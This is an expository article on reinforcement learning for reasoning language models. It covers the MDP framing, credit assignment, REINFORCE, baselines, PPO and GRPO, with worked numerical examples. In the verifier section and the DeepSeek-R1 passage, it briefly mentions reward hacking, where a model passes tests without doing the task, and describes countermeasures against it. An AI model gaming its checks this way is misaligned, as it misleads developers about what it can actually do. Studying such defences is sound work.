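# Reasoning in large language models as sequential decision-making: training objectives, planning and credit assignment

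## Background: language models, reasoning chains and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, often many pages, before it gives an answer. Since about 2024, developers have trained this behaviour largely by reinforcement learning. After the model attempts a problem, a program or another model checks the result, and an update makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Most of the technical difficulty in the subject arises because one attempt can contain thousands of choices, while the check usually returns a single number for all of them.

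### How a model writes

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Beam, a model that the AI company Reflection released in October 2026, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

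The prefix is everything written so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has added to it. If the model writes the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the single draws:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are tokens, so the policy is the language model.

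The model cannot erase tokens it has already generated, so a wrong number stays in the prefix and influences every later token. The model can correct the error only by writing more.

A reasoning chain, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the prompt and its final answer. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing a chain helps by allowing more computation before the answer and letting the model use intermediate results in later steps. Researchers first obtained such chains through prompting. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recounts that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the phrase "Let's think step by step", made models write intermediate steps and do much better on complex tasks.

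### What each stage of training learns from

Pre-training comes first and uses existing text. Beam was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. English web pages and computer code each made up about 35% of these, and scientific and technical material made up most of the rest. At every position, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Adjusting the network to reduce the total penalty produces a base model, which is good at continuing text of almost any kind. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, notes that pre-training does not settle how the model should behave, how it should solve long tasks, or how much computation it should spend on a given problem.

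Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining but applies it to different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) distinguishes pre-training and fine-tuning, which approximate a fixed, external dataset, from reinforcement learning, which works on what the model itself generates. A model that has only imitated clean solutions has had little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, while a model that trains on its own attempts gets that practice constantly. However, reinforcement learning provides much less feedback, since a reward may be one number for the whole text, whereas a demonstration gives the right next token at every position.

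The boundaries between training stages have blurred. Developers now insert a "mid-training" stage that mixes high-quality web text with examples of reasoning, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, doubts whether any base model still has only minimal chain-of-thought ability. So when reinforcement learning seems to produce reasoning from nothing, the model may have already learned some of it in earlier stages.

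### One problem, four attempts

A language model might be asked how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Both counts include the 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. If the model tries the problem four times, each complete attempt, including the reasoning chain and the answer, is called a rollout.

| Rollout | What the chain does | Answer | Reward |
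|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counts 33, 19 and 6 and combines them correctly | 46 | 1 |
| B | Adds 33 and 19 and stops | 52 | 0 |
| C | Wrongly includes 100 among the multiples of 5, then does everything else right | 47 | 0 |
| D | Reaches 52, rereads the question, notices the double counting and subtracts 6 | 46 | 1 |

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a final answer is correct. Here it only has to compare a number with 46. It returns 1 or 0, and this number is the outcome reward. The success rate is the probability that one rollout on this problem is correct. We can't observe it directly, but two correct rollouts out of four give a rough estimate of 0.5. Researchers also call the success rate pass@1, because it is the $k = 1$ case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. If rollouts are independent and the success rate is $p$, pass@k is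 $1 - (1-p)^k$, so a model with $p = 0.5$ has about a 94% chance of solving the problem at least once in four rollouts.

A typical update makes the tokens in rollouts A and D more likely and those in B and C less likely. B and D may have begun with the same words, but those words receive a reward of 0 in B and 1 in D. C receives the same 0 as B, even though most of C was sound.

Verifiers used in practice take more work to build than this one. DeepSeek-AI had its model put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For coding problems, it ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Reflection also had its model box its answers, and compared them with the reference answers using a symbolic algebra library. Its engineers found that the checker they started from rejected correct answers in an unfamiliar notation, such as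 a square root typed as "sqrt(13)", and accepted some wrong ones because it parsed the expressions incorrectly. They fixed the cases they found. For science questions, where the answer may be a phrase, they used a second language model to judge it.

Each software task needs its own verifier. Reflection used past changes to real code repositories and required that the tests fail before each change and pass after it. A model can still pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reflection therefore ran the tests in a separate environment that the model could not alter, and gave zero reward to any passing submission that a judge model classified as a hack. An outcome reward is only as reliable as these checks, and in this literature a "correct" answer always means one that the verifier accepted.

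### From human preferences to checkable answers

The first widely used recipe had no verifier in this sense. OpenAI's InstructGPT, in March 2022, began with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that people had written. People then compared pairs of model outputs, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), to train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scored highly. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting loop, in which the policy (the language model being trained) writes responses, the reward model scores them and the optimiser adjusts the policy, with a frozen copy of the original model used to limit drift. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that responses in this period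 were short, at around 500 tokens.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will learn to exploit them. Mathematics and programming offered a way to avoid this problem, because a program can check many of the answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) provided evidence that rewarding correct final answers was enough to draw out long, useful chains of reasoning.

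DeepSeek-AI published a detailed account of how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The reward covered only the correctness of the answer and the format of the response. At each training step the model generated 16 responses, or rollouts, for each of 32 questions, for a total of roughly 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compared the reward for each rollout with the rewards for the others on the same question and used the comparison to update the model. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining the answers of several rollouts raised it to 86.7%.

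The chains also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and came to include checking, backtracking and alternative approaches, though this training contained no demonstrations of them. DeepSeek-AI attributes the growth to the model alone, which is a little too strong. The engineers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. However, the higher limit only permitted longer chains, and the reward still had to favor them.

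R1-Zero's reasoning was also unpleasant to read, and it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a second round of fine-tuning, and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. The company also used reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

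Developers then extended the same idea to tasks in which the model acts. In a coding task, for example, the model might read a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message and try again. A turn is one model output followed by a response from a tool, program or user, and a run can contain dozens of turns. The responses become part of the prefix, although the model did not choose them. In many systems, the reward still comes only at the end of the run. One exception is Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026 after reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes graders that also judged how the model had approached many of the problems.

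### How long the chains are, and what the training costs

Zhang gives typical reasoning chain lengths of about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. At the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, the upper end is over 20,000 words, though the answer may be a single integer. Runs with tools are longer still, with 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up for repairing real software, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

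Comparable models differ considerably in how much text they generate. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports an average of 24,000 output tokens per task for Inkling Small, an earlier Thinking Machines model, and 45,000 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

All this writing has to happen during training too, and it has changed where the computing goes. Lambert's lecture, from December 2026, compares the two stages in GPU-hours, meaning the number of specialised chips multiplied by the hours they ran:

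| Model | Pre-training (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

According to Reflection's technical report, which supports the Beam row, the company used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks of pre-training, then about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning produced over 100 million rollouts, nearly twenty times the number for R1-Zero. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that the company ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated computing environments in which the model practises), including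 those for evaluations and experiments.

Lambert warns that reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because it spends much of its time sampling text, which uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. A high ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training can also reflect a small pre-training run. Inkling 2 Small has the highest ratio of the three, yet its reinforcement learning took about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. Its pre-training figure is Lambert's estimate, because the company gave the duration but not the number of chips.

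Still, the shift in computing from pre-training to post-training is hard to dispute. Lambert also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pre-training falls from 67% of the total to 7%, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

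On those figures, most of a leading developer's computing now goes into a process that includes sampling very long texts and learning from a very short assessment of each. Understanding that process requires answering three questions. The first is how to describe a chain as a sequence of decisions, including what the model chooses between at each point and what information it has when it chooses. The second is what quantity the training maximises, which for several common methods is not quite the success rate. The third is which decisions in a run of 100,000 tokens should get the credit when the only feedback is a single 1 or 0.

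## A reasoning chain as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning's standard model of a task with successive choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The agent starts in some state, and its policy picks an action. The agent then moves to the next state and may receive a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

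Text generation easily fits this description. The table applies the mapping from the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) to the counting problem, where rollouts B and D both reached 52 before B stopped and D continued.

| Part of the process | In text generation | In the counting problem |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prefix | The question plus "33 + 19 = 52" |
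| Action | The next token | An end marker (B) or "Wait" (D) |
| Transition | Append the token to the prefix | The prefix now ends in "52 Wait" |
| Reward | 0 until the end, then the verifier's 1 or 0 | 0 for 52, 1 for 46 |
| Policy | The language model | The probabilities of stopping and of going on |
| Episode | One rollout | B or D as a whole |

Most reinforcement learning also discounts later rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward a little for every step of delay, so the return from step $t$, the total that the policy tries to maximise, is

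$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma = 1$, so there is no discounting and the return equals the final reward, whatever the length of the chain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that discounting balances short-term against long-term reward, which is unnecessary when one score covers the whole response. A lower $\gamma$ would penalize longer chains. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the return at the first token would be about 0.90 of the final reward for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens and about 0.37 for one of 10,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues consider this a possible way to control length, though few researchers have tried it.

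### How text differs from games and robots

The transition rule is known and deterministic, since appending a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix. All the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. For a robot or a chess player, the next state also depends on things the policy doesn't control, such as wheel slip or the opponent's reply. Because a state is only text, a program can save any prefix and have the model continue from it as often as needed, which several methods use to estimate value. Many game simulators can also restart from a saved state, but a physical robot can't always return to an earlier one.

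The action set is the model's vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens for the LLaMA models (Chaudhari and colleagues) and 128,000 for Llama 3 (Yang and colleagues), compared with at most 361 points for a Go player. In practice the choice is much narrower. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out that pre-training and fine-tuning leave almost all the probability on a few tokens at each position. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a trained model, so the policy doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary, as it would if it started from random weights.

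A state also never repeats within a chain, because every action makes the prefix longer. Two rollouts share a state only for as long as they agree token for token. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and whatever a program has learned about that position applies to both. But a chain that begins "33 + 19" and one that begins "19 + 33" never share a state after they diverge, although any reader would call them the same argument. Beam's vocabulary allows about $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ continuations of three tokens, so no method can keep a table of what happened in each state. A method must either train a network to generalise across prefixes or do without a separate estimate for each prefix.

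Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) stress in *RL in Name Only?* that each state contains every action that led to it, so the Markov condition holds by construction. This is unusual because a state is normally meant to summarise the past, whereas a prefix records it in full.

Some systems differ from this standard setup. Yang and colleagues survey agents that periodically replace their history with a summary, and a method called PENCIL that erases intermediate reasoning once it is no longer needed, so the state no longer grows with every token. Other systems block tokens that would break a required grammar, or replace tokens with compact numerical codes that a second network turns into text, though researchers have tested such codes only on models of moderate size. Tool use also changes the process, since a tool's response may show only part of the situation.

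### Value and advantage

The useful thing about the MDP description is that it gives each prefix and each token a number of its own. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use the standard definitions. With a single final reward $R$ and no discounting, these come down to

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

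The value $V$ is the expected reward when the policy $\pi$ continues from prefix $s$. The action value $Q$ is the expected reward when the next token is $a$ and the policy continues from there. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better or worse that token is than the policy's average choice at the same prefix. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's choices at that prefix.

If the reward is either 1 or 0, its expected value is $1 \times \Pr(R=1) + 0 \times \Pr(R=0)$, which is the probability of success. The value of a prefix is therefore the probability that a continuation from it ends in a correct answer, and the value of the prompt alone is the success rate on that prompt.

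Value depends on the policy as well as the prefix, so a stronger model is more likely to reach a correct answer from the same half-finished chain. Value also doesn't measure whether the reasoning so far is sound. A prefix that contains a mistake can have a high value if the model usually corrects it later, and a flawless prefix can have a low value if the hard part is still to come.

Because the transition is certain, choosing a token and arriving at the longer prefix are the same event, so $Q(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. The advantage of a token is then the change in the chance of success as the token joins the prefix:

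$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

After the last token, the value equals the reward. The advantages along a rollout therefore sum to $R - V(x)$, the reward minus the success rate at the start, because the intermediate values cancel. Credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each choice contributed to the final reward, amounts to splitting this total among the tokens.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show how unevenly changes in value can be spread across a chain's steps. They estimated the value, or chance of success, at points inside real chains by sampling many continuations. In one chain, the model correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ in a certain case and then claimed that the only solution was $x = 0$. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 after that claim. In another chain, a correct counting step raised the estimate by 0.430.

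They also derive, from Bayes' rule, what makes a token good:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

The last fraction compares how common the token is among continuations that succeed with how common it is among those that fail. A token raises the value exactly when it is more common among the successes, whether or not it helps cause the success. A word that merely tends to appear when the model is on the right track therefore also has a positive advantage.

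### An example with two strategies

Suppose a model can attack a problem by strategy A or strategy B, and picks each half the time. A leads to a correct answer with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. To keep things simple, suppose also that the first token settles the strategy. The starting value is

$$V(x) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

Choosing A raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, an advantage of +0.3, while choosing B lowers it to 0.2, an advantage of −0.3. Bayes' rule gives the same result for A. Of the successful rollouts, 80% used A, compared with 20% of the failed ones, so choosing A multiplies the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8.

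The advantages of the tokens after the choice sum to what remains. If a rollout picks A, its later tokens have a combined advantage of +0.2 when it succeeds and −0.8 when it fails. The choice of A has an advantage of +0.3 in both cases, because it was the better choice regardless of what the model did afterwards.

These numbers change as the policy does, even though neither strategy gets any better or worse. Once training has raised the probability of A to 0.9, the starting value is 0.74. The advantage of A has shrunk to +0.06, because the policy's average is now close to the value of A, and the advantage of B is −0.54.

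### The whole answer as one action

A contextual bandit is another way to describe the problem. The agent sees a context, takes one action, and receives a reward. The context is the prompt, and the action is the complete response, including the reasoning chain, rather than a single token. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents both descriptions, as a token-level and a response-level MDP. The response-level MDP has no transition rule because nothing follows its only action.

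An action can also be an intermediate unit, such as a reasoning step (a line or paragraph, for example) or a segment of some other length. In tool use, a whole turn is a natural unit. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that training schemes define states and actions differently, but that any definition has to respect the order of the text and the Markov condition. Cutting the chain into consecutive blocks and appending one block at a time meets both requirements.

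All these descriptions share one goal. The expected reward on a prompt is

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y),$$

a sum over all possible responses $y$. The bandit description treats $\pi(y \mid x)$ as a single probability. The token-level description writes it as a product of one factor per token, and a step-level description groups the same factors into blocks. The product comes out the same however one groups the factors, and the reward for each response is the same too, so $J$ is identical, and so is the policy that maximises it.

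The choice affects what a training method tries to estimate. A token-level method can try to learn the value of every prefix and give each token its own advantage. A bandit method needs only the value of the prompt, and gives every token in the response the same number, $R - V(x)$. In the two-strategy example that number is +0.5 for any success and −0.5 for any failure, so a rollout that wisely chose A and then slipped on the arithmetic counts against A. Over many rollouts, though, the choice of A receives

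$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = +0.3,$$

which is its true advantage, though any single rollout is a noisy guide to it.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove a more general version. They worry that putting the whole reward on the last token is artificial, because a reader can grasp the core of a response after the first 80% of it. So they assume that each token has a true but unobservable reward, and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards. They prove that the score alone is then enough to compute an update that is correct on average. This removes one objection to whole-response rewards, but it does not establish how many rollouts the averaging will take.

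The equivalence weakens when the rollouts come from a slightly different policy. This is normal in practice because the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities. The usual correction reweights the data by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Han and Hu explain that a bandit method needs the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens is just 0.1% more likely under the new policy, the product is about 22,000, and one such rollout can outweigh all the others. Token-by-token ratios stay close to 1, but they correct only the choice made at each prefix, not how often the policy reaches that prefix. They therefore give an unbiased estimate of a different quantity, which approximates the true objective while the two policies are close.

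### The case for each description

Ahmadian and colleagues argued early on for treating a whole response as a single action. They reasoned that modelling partial responses is unnecessary because transitions are deterministic and only complete responses receive a true reward. They tested this on summaries and dialogue, with a reward model trained on human preferences and GPT-4 judging the results. The cleanest comparison is between REINFORCE, which they applied to whole responses, and a basic token-level policy gradient with a learned baseline for each prefix. REINFORCE won 70.7% of comparisons against reference summaries, and the token-level method won 70.4%. On dialogue, REINFORCE led by 1.5 points with one model and 3 with another. PPO did much worse on dialogue, but it differs from REINFORCE in several other ways. The responses were also very short by current standards, averaging from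 about 16 to 104 tokens in one of the dialogue experiments, depending on the method, so these results are weak evidence about chains of 10,000 tokens.

Samineni and colleagues argue that the sequential description adds nothing for methods like GRPO. They point out that each state is just the list of past actions, and that GRPO gives every token in a response an equal share of the credit. They conclude that generating a response amounts to taking one large action, and that training resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, sorted into correct and incorrect. In their tests on school mathematics and number puzzles, a fine-tuning method that learned from both kinds of attempt performed about as well as GRPO. The point about states is true of text generation in general, but equal credit is a design choice in GRPO, so the conclusion doesn't apply to methods that give tokens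 different amounts of credit.

The most developed sequence-level method is *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than TPPO. It changes the critic in PPO, a second network that predicts the value of each prefix. *SPPO* plots a critic's predictions along correct and incorrect chains and shows that the two sets of curves overlapped until the last few tokens. The credit a token received therefore depended more on its position than on its contribution. In SPPO, the critic predicts only the success rate on the prompt. The method subtracts that prediction from the reward and applies the difference to every token. It needs only one rollout per problem, whereas GRPO needs a group.

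They trained two small reasoning models on mathematics, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The scores are average accuracies over five benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per problem | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO, 1 rollout per problem | 48.06 | 58.11 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is one point or less, which is weak evidence that it is better. The saving in time is more persuasive, since SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. SPPO and PPO were also compared on five classic control tasks, such as getting an underpowered car up a hill, rewritten so that the only reward was a 1 or 0 at the end. SPPO solved two of the longer tasks, on which PPO hardly learned at all. This is decent evidence that a poor critic for every prefix is worse than a rough one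 for the prompt. A good critic for every prefix might still help, and PPO did gain four points on the larger model. SPPO is also less purely sequence-level than its description suggests, because it still limits the change in each token's probability separately.

On the other side, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) called it a contradiction that developers learn the reward as if the response were one action and then run PPO token by token. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) proposed to resolve the mismatch with Reinforced Token Optimization, which gives every token a reward. Its theoretical argument is that token rewards can reduce the number of responses a learner must try to find the best one. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses $H$ tokens long, a learner that sees only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$. With a score for each token,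 $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ are enough, where $\xi$ is small if a strong reference model gives some response a high probability. For a vocabulary of two tokens, responses 20 tokens long and $\xi = 3$, that is 16 responses instead of more than a million.

In the proof, the token scores are the log-probabilities that the strong reference model gives to each token, so the learner gets detailed guidance from a model that already produces good responses. A verifier that returns a single 1 or 0 doesn't provide that detail. The proof shows only that more information helps, which few people on the other side would deny.

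The practical version gets its token scores from a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A token's score depends on how much more probable that training made it. Starting from Llama-3-8B, the method scored 27.0% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after adjustment for response length, compared with 19.5% for PPO. It reached PPO's level with an eighth of the data. These gains were on chat, not long reasoning. For all such methods, He and colleagues ask whether the improvement comes from working token by token or from the extra information, and the chat results can't separate these two explanations.

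TPPO is a more direct reply to the sequence-level camp, because it uses no reward beyond the final 1 or 0. Wang and colleagues agree that ordinary critics fail. They tested whether PPO's critic could tell if the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a chain. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. TPPO's critic adds up a small contribution from each token, following the Bayes' rule formula, instead of scoring each prefix separately. Average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 points over PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Yet in a controlled test the new critic got the direction right only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss, so more accurate credit for individual steps may not fully explain the gain.

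## From one final reward to a change in the model

Whether a method scores whole responses or single tokens, it has to use the score to change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. It usually does this with the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the expected reward fastest. Training estimates this direction and takes a small step along it.

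Write $\theta$ for the parameters. In the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$, only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

No computer can sum over every possible response. But calculus gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself writes:

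$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

A handful of rollouts is enough to estimate an average, if noisily. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

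This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples a rollout, gets its reward, finds the direction in parameter space that makes each token more likely, and steps along the sum of those directions multiplied by the reward. It never differentiates the reward, so the verifier can be any program, including a test suite. Lambert writes all policy-gradient methods in this form, as a direction for each token times a number for how good the token was. The methods differ mainly in how they compute that number and how they limit the step.

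With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the base model must already solve some of the problems. If every rollout fails, every term in the gradient estimate is zero, and refining the algorithm cannot change that.

### Subtracting a baseline

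REINFORCE is correct on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged, because the extra term is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 for any parameters, so their changes add up to 0. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled response, though $b$ can depend on the prompt.

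A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how the baseline affects the noise. Its success rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p = 0.75$ for a success and $-p = -0.25$ for a failure.

| Baseline | Update after a success | Update after a failure | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 (the success rate) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
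| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Using the success rate as the baseline more than halves the variance, so the same precision takes fewer than half as many rollouts. A baseline of 0.75 removes the noise completely, but only in this toy model. The mean reward is not generally the best baseline in other settings either. According to Han and Hu, the best constant baseline is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared size of each rollout's gradient. They expect it to be higher than the mean reward in practice, because longer responses have larger gradients and also tend to earn higher rewards.

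### Four rollouts, one success

The success rate isn't known during training, so it has to be estimated. The method that needs the least compute is to sample several rollouts on the same problem and compare their rewards. Suppose four rollouts on a hard problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives 0.75 for the correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one.

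Strictly, this breaks the condition in the proof, because each rollout's own reward is part of the mean. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, avoids this by subtracting the average reward of the other three rollouts. The correct rollout then gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong rollout gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. These are the centred values multiplied by 4/3, and Han and Hu show that the factor is always $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ rollouts. Breaking the condition is therefore harmless, because a constant factor only changes the step size, which the developer sets anyway.

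Every token in a rollout gets the same number. If the correct rollout contains 5,000 tokens, all 5,000 get 0.75, including 800 tokens spent on a wrong turn that the model later abandoned.

### PPO and the importance ratio

The REINFORCE formula holds only for rollouts from the current policy. Sampling is expensive, so developers would like to make several updates from one batch, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. PPO, from 2017, corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token, the new probability divided by the old:

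$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token that the new policy would choose twice as often counts double. PPO multiplies the ratio by an estimate $\hat A_t$ of the token's advantage, which comes from a critic, and limits the result:

$$\min\big(r_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10% when the model sampled it. If the token's advantage is positive, updates can raise its probability to 12%. Above that, the expression is flat, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls below 8%. The minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction.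 If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 5%, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update still raises the token's probability.

Clipping acts on individual tokens and does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can still move a token's probability past the limit when its own gradient is zero.

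### GRPO

PPO's critic is usually another model about as large as the policy. By Lambert's count, that brings the total to four: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to do without the critic, partly to save memory and partly because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO takes its baseline from a group of rollouts, as RLOO does, and keeps PPO's clipped ratio. For a rollout $i$ with $T_i$ tokens, it computes an average over the tokens,

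$$L_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t \le T_i} \Big\{ \min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} \Big\},$$

and it maximises the expected mean of $L_i$ over the $G$ rollouts in a group. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

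For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation divides by 0.5 and gets 1.5 and −0.5.) If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO maximise a transform of the success rate instead of the success rate itself.

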